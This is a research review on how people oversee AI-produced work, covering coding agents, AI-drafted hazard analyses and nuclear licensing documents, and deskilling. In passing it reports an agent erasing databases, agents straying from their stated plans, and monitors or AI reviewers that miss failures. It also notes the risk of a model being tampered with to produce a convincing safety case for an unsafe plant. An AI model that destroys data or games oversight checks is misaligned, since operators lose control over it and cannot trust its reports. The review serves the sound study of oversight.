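Official investigations of outages or injuries could show which defects reviewers had approved, but He and colleagues had no incident records from their company. The best-known accidents with coding agents involve harmful actions by the agent itself rather than defects in reviewed code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* mentions one in which an agent from the software company Replit erased databases, but this case shows little about what reviewers miss when they read code.

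### How developers supervise agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. All used AI agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, which also employs the researchers. The paper describes four kinds of supervision.

Developers did some of the oversight before the agent started. They set limits, for example by listing files that the agent must never delete or by writing a standing description of the project for it to follow. Several kept the default settings. Many also planned the task with the agent, questioned its proposals and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. One wrote the hardest lines himself when the agent repeatedly failed to do what he meant.

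Developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. The tasks were small and finished quickly, so developers could wait for the result. When they noticed an agent going wrong, correcting it midway often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Developers therefore did most of their checking afterwards. They read the changed lines, ran tests or asked another LLM to assess the code. How closely they read depended on the project. One developer working on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Others let agents work almost unchecked on prototypes.

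The developers found the code harder to read because they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Asking the agent for a correction created more work because the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the developer had to review everything again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used to cope:

- They judged the agent's plan instead of its code, although agents do not always follow their plans.
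- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after checking that the lines "looked legit".

The second shortcut is risky if an AI also wrote the tests. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the working records of a codebase written entirely by AI. The AI wrote code on 105 occasions, and 15 of these introduced errors that were corrected before the code was saved to the project's history. Eight of the errors were in the tests, four were in the code itself, and three were failures to update a test. Studies that start from the saved history would miss all of these errors.

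Giving LLMs better instructions may not fix the weak tests they write. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave LLMs a description of what each program should do and inputs known to trigger its faults. The resulting tests still caught at most about 30% of the faults in LLM-generated code. Those faults may not be typical of real software, but a developer who relies on such tests alone could miss most faults.

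One developer ran the same request through two agents and felt more confident when their results matched, although two agents can miss the same problems.

The researchers relied on what skilled developers at well-resourced companies said in interviews about how they work, and did not measure how many errors each habit let through. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks. A shortcut that works for reviewing 50 lines of code may fail for the thousands of lines an agent writes over several hours.

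### When the checks themselves fail

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a woman with no formal software training who used AI agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, with tools for note-taking, scheduling and payroll. She could not review the code herself, so a second agent reviewed each change. She then tried the change on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The agents had no access to real patient data.

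This worked best for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. The clearest failures were in background functions that she could observe only through reports from other software:

- **Backups.** Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- **Audits.** One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
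- **Recovery.** A monitor mistook a long-running task for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

A report can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because it may leave out checks that returned no result. If 90 of 100 checks return a result and 88 of those pass, the report shows a pass rate of 98%. But only 88% of all the checks are known to have passed, and the ten without results may be the most important.

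Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with established lists of security risks and rules, and found they covered 69 of 84 items. Having a check for a risk does not mean it works, as the backup monitors showed. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may also have shared its blind spots.

This case involves one operator and one platform, and nobody compared the platform's defects with those of conventionally built software. A trained engineer would probably have designed better monitors. But even an expert who read every line of the backup code would have had to restore a backup to be sure the code worked.

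### A checking tool for automotive code

The AUMOVIO pilot described in *Generation and Verification* is closer to safety-critical practice. Nine developers used an AI assistant for two weeks on real car software written in C and C++. They could run its checking tool themselves instead of relying on the assistant to run it when needed. Researchers from Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO both built and evaluated the assistant.

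In a survey at the end of the pilot, the checking tool was narrowly the most used, with four of ten selections against three each for the tools that generated and edited code. The researchers kept no usage logs and did not record how many defects the tool found. The pilot therefore shows that some developers valued a separate check, but not that it made their review more effective.

A better score from such a tool does not necessarily mean safer code. The researchers' rule checker found an average of 2.45 coding violations per C function in code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written for production, and 1.22 in code from the best-scoring AI model. The engineers had often left out a safety check because another part of the program already made it unnecessary, but the checker looked at one function at a time and counted the omission as a violation. The AI-written code added such checks everywhere,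 which improved its score. The extra checks also take up memory and can make the code's timing harder to analyse.

In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers' code had fewer coding violations than any model's. The developers in the pilot did not fully trust the AI's output in either case. One of the nine said it always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never.

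### What carries over to safety-critical software?

Reverting to an earlier version is a much weaker safeguard when software controls a machine. A company that runs an online service can restore the old version once customers complain. If a defect in the robot's arm software injures a resident, restoring the old version can only prevent further injuries.

Safety-critical teams are also less free to skip human review. In automotive work like AUMOVIO's, every change needs a review before anyone commits it, and safety standards may set rules for the reviewer's independence and tools. Too much code would therefore lead to shallow reviews more than missing ones. The project's records would look the same, because reviewers leave an approval whether they spend two minutes on a change or two hours.

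However, the volume may rise more slowly in safety-critical fields. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI increased developers' output by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Much safety-critical software is old, and its developers spend a large part of their time on verification, which writing code faster does not shorten. The increase for a new product such as the robot might be closer to that at an ordinary software company.

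The problem with background functions probably carries over most directly, because many safety functions run only when something else has failed. An engineer can watch the robot's arm pick up a cup every day without learning whether its emergency stop works. A monitor might confirm that the stop software is loaded, just as the healthcare platform's monitors confirmed that backup steps had run. To find out whether the arm stops, someone has to trigger the emergency stop while the arm is moving.

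## What happens when AI drafts hazard analyses and licence applications?

Reviewers cannot test a hazard analysis by running it, as programmers can with AI-written code, so the first sign of an omitted hazard may be an accident. Several teams have tested AI drafts of hazard analyses and nuclear safety documents. They found that the drafts took little time to produce and often contained serious errors, but they did not measure how many of those errors a reviewer would catch.

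### How a HAZOP works

Chemical plants often use a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers divides the drawing of a plant into parts, such as a pipe or a tank, and states what each part should do. The team then combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to describe deviations from the design. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would happen next, and what would prevent harm.

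Suppose a pump sends cooling water around a tank in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump loses power | The tank overheats and may burst | Temperature alarm and relief valve |
| Less flow | Scale narrows the pipe | The tank slowly overheats | Flow meter with an alarm |
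| Something as well as water | Corrosion opens a hole in the tank wall | The chemical spreads through the cooling pipes | Regular tests of the water |

The guide words lead the team through every question on the grid, but the team still has to come up with the answers. Under "no flow", the team might think of a power cut but not of a contractor who closes a valve for maintenance and forgets to reopen it. Some accidents also require two deviations at once, and a team that considers deviations one at a time may miss them. There is no complete list of hazards to check the worksheet against, so nobody can confirm in advance that it covers everything.

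Comparing two lists helps a little in estimating how many hazards are missing from both. Suppose two teams work separately and list 40 and 35 hazards, with 28 in common. The second team found 70% of the first team's hazards. If it also found 70% of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total, and the two teams together have listed 47. But this estimate is too low if both teams find the same hazards hard to spot. If an engineer and an LLM overlook the same things, their lists would overlap heavily and their combined list would look nearly complete.

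### How good are AI-drafted hazard analyses?

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared worksheets generated by four LLMs with one prepared by experts. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini were given the same plant drawing and prompt. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they generated were valid.

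A worksheet can score well for similarity and still be mostly wrong, because two worksheets about the same plant use many of the same words. "The valve fails open and pressure rises" differs by one word from "the valve fails closed and pressure rises", but perhaps only one of them can happen.

Gemini generated the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios was within the study's range, an engineer would have to find the 7 to 13 valid ones among them. Llama's worksheets cost about one US cent each, so almost all the money spent on using such a draft would pay for the engineer's time.

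The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards. A procedure such as checking a valve every hour fails if the operator is distracted, while a relief valve opens without the operator having to act.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models do better at describing a plant from its documents. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave three AI tools the same prompt to describe the main structures of a test facility for small reactors. The evaluators scored each draft from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

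| Criterion | Microsoft drafting tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical language | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The GPT-4o draft gave the containment building's maximum leak rate as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, nearly double the 5,500 in the design document. The other two drafts gave the correct figure.

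Even the top-scoring draft may have contained an error. The evaluators quote its description of the reactor's protection system as an example of good technical detail. The passage describes two-out-of-four voting, in which the reactor shuts down when two of four channels detect trouble, but lists only three channels. The fourth may appear elsewhere, or the source documents may contain the same mismatch. A careful reviewer would want to know the reason, but the evaluators gave full marks without mentioning the missing channel.

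The scores don't show how well newer models would do on a HAZOP. They cover a single section, which involved describing structures from supplied documents, and that is easier than thinking of a hazard that no document mentions.

### Wrong entries and missing entries

An engineer who doubts a leak rate can check it in the design document, but if the analysis omits a hazard, there is no statement for the engineer to check.

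In Lee and colleagues' study, 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models listed were valid, but this figure doesn't measure how many real scenarios they missed. A model could score higher by listing only the five most obvious scenarios, but the worksheet would be more dangerous because it would leave out other real hazards.

How easily a reviewer can spot an omission also depends on the method:

- **Failure-mode tables** take each component and ask how it could fail. The parts list shows whether a component is missing from the table, though not whether a type of failure is.
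- **Fault trees** start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the draft leaves out a branch, the calculated probability of the accident will be too low, and the number itself gives no hint of this.
- **Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA)** looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular situation, such as the elder-care robot moving its arm while the resident leans on it. The reviewer has to know the situation to notice that it is missing.

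Technical settings can determine what a draft leaves out. The Microsoft tool that Sinha Roy and colleagues tested cuts its source documents into pieces and retrieves the ones that seem relevant. When neighbouring pieces did not overlap, the draft covered the reactor building but did not reliably cover the cooling system. When the tool used only the closest matches, the draft read smoothly but omitted the figures for wind and snow loads. The researchers generated only one draft for most settings, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, a reviewer who saw only one draft could not know that another setting would have included more.

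Some developers try to catch errors earlier. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes an assistant from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. An engineer first corrects a description of the system. The assistant then lists possible hazards for the engineer to edit, and finally proposes ratings for their severity and likelihood. Checking the description first makes sense because the later steps depend on it. If the description of the elder-care robot never mentions dementia, the assistant is unlikely to list the second dose of medicine as a hazard. The developers say this structure makes the output easier to review, but they don't report how many hazards engineers add or miss.

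### What safety analysts found in a nuclear draft

A company that wants to operate a reactor has to explain in writing why the reactor is safe, and the documents can be very long. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, spent more than 250,000 staff hours reviewing one application from the reactor developer NuScale. The Department of Energy authorises some test reactors through a separate process.

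Sinha Roy and colleagues used the Microsoft tool with GPT-4o to draft the first chapter of a preliminary safety analysis for that process. The chapter described a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside a real test facility. Nuclear safety analysts then reviewed the draft and found several kinds of problem:

- **Systems the reactor does not have.** The draft described emergency core cooling and control with boric acid, which belong to other types of reactor.
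- **Wrong values.** It gave a power of 600 megawatts of heat, but the facility can host reactors of up to 20.
- **Missing information.** It contained few numbers and did not clearly state which systems were important to safety or where one system ended and another began.
- **Leftover text.** It included instructions from the prompt, first-person remarks and parts of conversations between AI agents.

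Information was missing partly because the reactor was hypothetical, so some values did not exist yet, and partly because the tool could not read tables or images in the source documents.

The analysts knew that an AI had written the chapter. One commented that the AI "may be thinking of HTGRs in general", meaning high-temperature gas reactors. The leftover text would have made any reader suspicious. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would also leave out many of these warning signs, so reviewers might find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

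The analysts estimated that starting from the draft would cut the time to produce the safety analysis by about half. This is an expert judgement, not a timed comparison. The estimate is plausible even for a flawed draft, because a document with the right headings and many of the right sources can save work.

The laboratory had planned a stricter test. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025), a plan with the same title as the later case study, proposed comparing the AI's document with one that the Department of Energy had already approved. Experts who had not helped write the approved version would score the AI's document. Department staff would then carry out a mock review using the same criteria as for a real submission. But the case study used a newer template, so there was no approved document for a direct comparison. The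 analysts gave comments instead of scores, and there was no mock review.

### Making gaps visible

Another team at the laboratory built a tool that marks what it cannot find. As Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, in *From Data to Evidence*, explain, it works in five steps:

1. It divides the source documents into passages and records where each one came from.
2. For each section of the report, it retrieves relevant passages and checks whether they cover the topics that NRC guidance requires.
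3. An LLM writes the section from those passages, cites a source for each claim, and inserts a marker wherever information is missing.
4. Software flags sentences that do not closely resemble any of the passages, and a second LLM can then judge the flagged sentences.
5. The tool compares figures across sections and lists any that disagree.

The team tried the tool on the safety report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The LLM drafted 47 sections in about 90 minutes and inserted 201 markers for missing information. The tool also found three conflicts between sections, including two different values for the reactor's power.

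The first draft contained four critical factual errors. For example, one section described the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium, but it is low-enriched. The tool had retrieved general NRC guidance for other types of reactor, and the LLM had written from that. A sentence like this can cite a real document and closely resemble its wording, so the software may not flag it. The citation shows where the claim came from, but the reviewer still has to judge whether it applies to this reactor.

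Mandelli and colleagues fixed the problems by changing the instructions and redrafting nine sections, and they report that no unsupported claims remained. But they already knew which errors to fix. A different reactor would probably bring different errors, which the team would have to find first.

The markers for missing information are an advantage over ordinary drafting. Mandelli and colleagues point out that a human author who lacks information may write fluent prose that hides the gap from reviewers. The tool can mark what is missing because NRC guidance lists the topics each section must cover. A HAZOP is done largely to find hazards that nobody has thought of, and the tool cannot mark those as missing in the same way because no guidance lists them.

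### A 208-page document in a day

The Department of Energy (2026) announced in March that an AI tool had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day. A team of people would typically take four to six weeks. The tool, Everstar's Gordian, converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the format that the NRC requires for a commercial licence.

Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the document was one chapter of an application. Experts had written both the safety analyses that went into it and detailed instructions for each step. The tool therefore had to do much less safety reasoning than if it had started from a reactor design.

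One expert reviewed the result. The Department of Energy praised its "quality, rigor, and depth" in an announcement. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert considered it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. The spokesperson also said that the tool needed to better distinguish safety limits from operating ranges.

Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 300 to 350°C and must never exceed 400°C. If an application gives 400°C as the top of the normal range, operators could follow the document exactly and run the reactor with no safety margin.

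The one day doesn't include checking the generated document. At an hour a page, one expert would need about five working weeks to check all 208 pages. The tool could still save a lot of labour, because the four to six weeks are for a whole team. But the saving depends on how carefully people read the document, and an organisation could make the saving look larger by reading less.

The department also cites a study for the claim that AI could cut both drafting time and regulatory review time by "as much as 50 percent". Sinha Roy and colleagues use almost the same sentence in the laboratory's test plan, where they present the saving as a possibility. The analysts in the later case study estimated a similar saving for drafting, but nobody in that study tested regulatory review.

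### Can AI review an AI's documents?

The Department of Energy plans to add a reviewing agent that will compare AI-generated documents with NRC guidance and confirm that they are ready to submit. It is also developing a system to give Gordian's work a confidence grade.

A reviewing agent could be very useful for finding contradictions between chapters, because people find this kind of checking tedious and software can compare every figure with every other. The Microsoft tool has a feature for validating whole documents, but it was not working during Sinha Roy and colleagues' case study, and the analysts found repetition and inconsistencies throughout the chapter.

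An application can, however, address every topic the guidance requires and still omit a hazard, because the guidance doesn't list everything that could go wrong at a particular plant. An agent that uses the same model as the drafting tool may also overlook the same problems. The second LLM in Mandelli and colleagues' tool examines only the sentences that the software has flagged, so it can't catch errors that the earlier check missed.

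A high confidence grade could also give a busy expert a reason to read a document less closely. Before relying on such grades, the department would need to know how often highly graded documents contain serious errors.

### How the regulator uses AI

The NRC is also adopting AI for its own work. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by Flanders, the agency's chief AI officer at the time, lists uses such as reviewing applications to renew a licence or raise a reactor's power, preparing inspections, supporting rulemaking and writing first drafts. Rulemaking deserves particular care because an error in a rule can affect every plant it applies to.

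Under the plan, the NRC will measure progress in seven areas, including productivity, staff skills, governance and public confidence, but not the share of errors that its reviewers find.

Most of these uses were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), but the NRC had already deployed SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that answers employees' questions using NRC documents. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, as did the drafting tool in Sinha Roy and colleagues' case study. An applicant's drafting tool and a reviewer's chatbot could therefore miss the same problems. However, the NRC has also been testing Google's models, and its experts can still read the application themselves.

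In June, an NRC official said that AI was shortening licensing reviews by months (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Reviews could be shorter because staff find the right documents faster or because they read fewer of them, and the time saved does not show which.

NRC officials say they want to protect human judgement. In FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, one official says that experts are "always validating" the output. The article also names the NRC as a partner in the Gordian demonstration, although the Department of Energy's announcement does not. If the NRC did take part, it could one day review applications drafted by a tool it had helped to test.

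By September, the NRC was preparing a new AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* quotes the agency's new chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, who wants technical reviewers to find information faster without compromising the quality or independence of the agency's decisions. Speed is much easier to measure than quality or independence.

### Does AI drafting defeat the purpose of licensing?

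The Department of Energy and the developers argue that AI can speed up clerical work while experts remain in charge. Under the department's approach, experts handle design and validation. Supporters also expect better documents, because the tools can link claims to their sources and find inconsistencies that several rounds of human review might miss.

Human drafts contain errors too, and none of these evaluations compared the number of errors in an AI draft with the number in a human first draft. It is therefore unclear whether the 201 gaps and the wrong fuel description are more or less serious than the errors in an ordinary first draft.

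Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf argue against AI drafting in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, saying that the developers misunderstand what licensing is for. Engineers learn about a plant's risks by working through the analysis, comparing designs and explaining why the plant is safe. The document records that understanding, so a company that generates it without doing the work may not understand its own plant. British nuclear safety principles, for example, require operators to show that they understand the hazards of their site.

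They also doubt that human review would solve the problem. A convincing draft can still contain subtle errors or omissions, and automation bias makes these harder to catch. They expect that checking a draft thoroughly enough would take longer than writing the document by hand. As a parallel, they cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The study is weak evidence about nuclear drafting today because it tested AI tools from early 2025 and programming differs from licensing.

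Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence on accuracy is also dated. They cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. The models had no documents to consult, whereas the nuclear tools write from supplied documents. Guerra and Khlaaf contrast these scores with the 95% to 99% reliability they say nuclear systems need, but accuracy on factual questions and the reliability of equipment are different measures.

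Security is a separate objection. Licensing documents can contain sensitive information about reactor designs and nuclear fuel, and Guerra and Khlaaf warn that AI companies' systems could expose it to people who want to build weapons. An attacker might also tamper with a model or its data so that it produces a convincing safety case for an unsafe plant. Better accuracy would not remove either risk. The Gordian demonstration avoided exposing sensitive information by using publicly available documents, but Nuclear News reports that the next phase would require a secure system.

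The argument about understanding does not depend on the accuracy of the models either. It may become stronger as they improve, because better models make it easier for a company to submit a good document that its staff could not have written. Sinha Roy and colleagues present it as a benefit that a team without nuclear safety specialists produced their draft, but Guerra and Khlaaf would see this as a reason for concern.

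How far the objection applies depends on what people did before the AI started writing. In the Gordian demonstration, experts had already analysed the reactor, and the tool converted their work into another format. In the laboratory's test plan, Sinha Roy and colleagues go further, describing accident analyses as "repetitive tasks" that AI could automate. An accident analysis contains many judgements about what could fail and what would happen next, so automating it could remove the work through which engineers learn about the plant.

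Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, warn against both over-reliance on LLMs and unwarranted rejection of them in safety-critical engineering. They propose choosing safeguards according to how independently the LLM works, how much harm its errors could do, and how easily people can inspect its output. Under that approach, an engineer might accept AI help with reformatting a chapter but not with deciding which accidents to analyse.

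### Does slow review protect against over-reliance?

Slow document review removes the time pressure that pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgements, but Stein argues that reviewers benefit only if they use the time to form their own view. Written justifications have the same limitation, because a reviewer can produce the required document by copying the AI's reasoning into the record without doing the review.

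Stein also warns that testing human oversight when a tool is introduced may not predict how well that oversight works two years later, because reviewers can grow used to a reliable tool over months or years.

Having several reviewers may not help if each assumes that another has checked the AI's work. Suppose one reviewer working alone would miss 40% of the errors in a document. If three reviewers each rely on the other two and miss 75%, about 42% of the errors will get past all three (0.75³) even if their misses are independent, which is slightly worse than having one reviewer.

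In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, but simply having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. This suggests that signing a form will help only if the signer feels responsible for the judgement.

Stein uses a military example to show how a whole organisation can come to trust a machine too much. In 2003, operators of the American Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people, after the system classified the aircraft as threats. A later analysis blamed the system's development, the operators' training and the organisation's culture, as well as the crews. Document review is much slower than air defence, but a regulator could also train its staff to trust a tool without teaching them to question it.

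Under existing NRC guidance, a regulated company that automates part of a control room has to justify the choice and show that operators can take over if the automation fails. Stein wants the NRC to apply the same discipline to its own use of AI.

Stein acknowledges that direct evidence about AI-assisted nuclear review is scarce. The Idaho evaluations don't fill this gap, because the analysts were testing an unfamiliar tool and had reason to look for faults. To find out whether habituation is a serious problem, researchers would have to spend several years following reviewers who use AI in their ordinary work.

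## Do people who delegate lose the skills that review requires?

People who let AI do part of a task can become worse at doing it themselves, and the clearest evidence comes from people who are still learning. Researchers have not yet directly tested whether people who delegate also become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people who delegate work to AI lose the skills needed to review it, because reviewing requires expertise, people build and keep expertise through practice, and delegation takes that practice away. In the article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them could eventually lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. The same could happen to an engineer who last wrote a hazard table from scratch two years ago. On this view, better AI makes the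 problem worse because people delegate more of the work.

The article is an opinion piece, and its argument could fail at any step. Reviewers may need different skills from authors, experts may keep their skills with little practice, and reviewing may itself provide enough practice.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning the AI's errors

*Deskilling* means losing a skill one already had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to delegate may be reasonable even though the skill slowly fades. It describes deskilling as the easiest harm to notice, because people get worse at assessments they used to pass, and in principle the simplest to treat, because they can resume the practice they gave up.

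A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. This is harder to notice than losing a skill, because there is no earlier performance to compare with. The trainee also has no old habits to resume as a remedy.

People can also learn the AI's errors. In the image-classification experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants kept making a biased AI's mistakes after it stopped advising them. An engineer who has read hundreds of AI-drafted tables might likewise come to believe that unexpected arm motion is always a minor hazard. More practice would not correct that belief unless someone pointed out the mistake.

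### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths during a colonoscopy, and then turned it on or off depending on the date of the examination. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

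The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth (adenoma) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

A before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the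 instrument out. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had not introduced AI would have helped.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had without AI before the tool was introduced. The difference could be due to chance. It could also be that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had begun to search less carefully and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

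One centre accounts for much of the fall. Its detection rate dropped from 39.7% to about 28%, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that more ordinary rates tend to follow unusually high ones. Without that centre, the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which chance could more easily explain.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the average number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. The first point is weak, because adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, close to the 21% relative fall in the main result. The second is stronger, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. If the doctors did get worse, they probably missed mostly less advanced growths.

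Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, propose that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task. For example, they might spend less effort on scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel.

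The Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. They also pointed to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying. That comparison supports the idea that unused skills fade, but flying by hand is partly physical, and the skills needed to review a document may fade at a different rate.

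### Did later studies find the same effect?

A larger Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

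| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their later detection rate of 36.3% mostly reflects which doctors did the examinations rather than lasting improvement. Three of those with lower detection rates performed few examinations in the last phase, and the apparent improvement almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between doctors.

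The trial does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. They gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are among those AI helps most with.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the study defended in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) does not fit this explanation well. Its doctors also worked both with and without AI for three years, and their detection without AI did not decline. Those with high detection rates even kept their improvement when the AI was off. However, the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could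 have hidden a loss of skill.

### Learning to program with AI

The evidence about learning is firmer because it includes randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes, and a randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

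The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The gap reported in the paper is slightly smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so the problem was not confined to beginners.

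The gap was largest on debugging questions. Finding and diagnosing errors is one of the skills a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which may be how they learned. The gap was smallest on questions about reading code, which reviewers also need to do. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so it is less reliable than the overall result.

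Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
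| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those who had no AI. This suggests that asking AI for explanations harms learning less than asking it for solutions. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

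The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few weeks of work with Trio. Interviews with 13 junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) suggest that some of the difference could last. Most said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. Twelve described no longer asking senior colleagues how to implement something, because the AI answered first. Those conversations had also given senior colleagues a chance to see what a junior had misunderstood.

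### Does lost skill make people worse at review?

None of the studies above directly tested whether people who delegate become worse at review. Researchers would have to follow people who delegate a task and similar people who don't, then give both groups the same AI-generated work and count the errors each finds. The colonoscopy studies measured how doctors performed without AI, and Shen and Tamkin used a quiz.

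*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a second programming experiment, comes closer to answering this question. In it, 54 computer science students built a web game. Half used an agent that edited their code and showed them each change to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students who used the agent produced more accurate code but understood it much less well. Accepting or rejecting changes evidently taught them less than writing the code would have.

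Students who scored higher on an earlier quiz about web programming understood the final code better, even when the agent had written it. This supports the first step of the argument, that reviewing requires expertise. But some of the questions tested whether students remembered their code, whereas a reviewer has the code on the screen. Students who used the agent did not do clearly worse on questions about what would happen if a piece of code changed, which are closer to a reviewer's job.

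In the medical experiments, more experienced radiologists were also somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions. But an expert who has stopped practising, unlike a novice, may remember what kinds of error to look for.

People's confidence in their checking may also decline. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a survey repeated three times, participants' confidence that they could verify answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7% to 68.1% as AI use became routine. This doesn't show that they caught fewer errors, since some may have become more realistic about their abilities.

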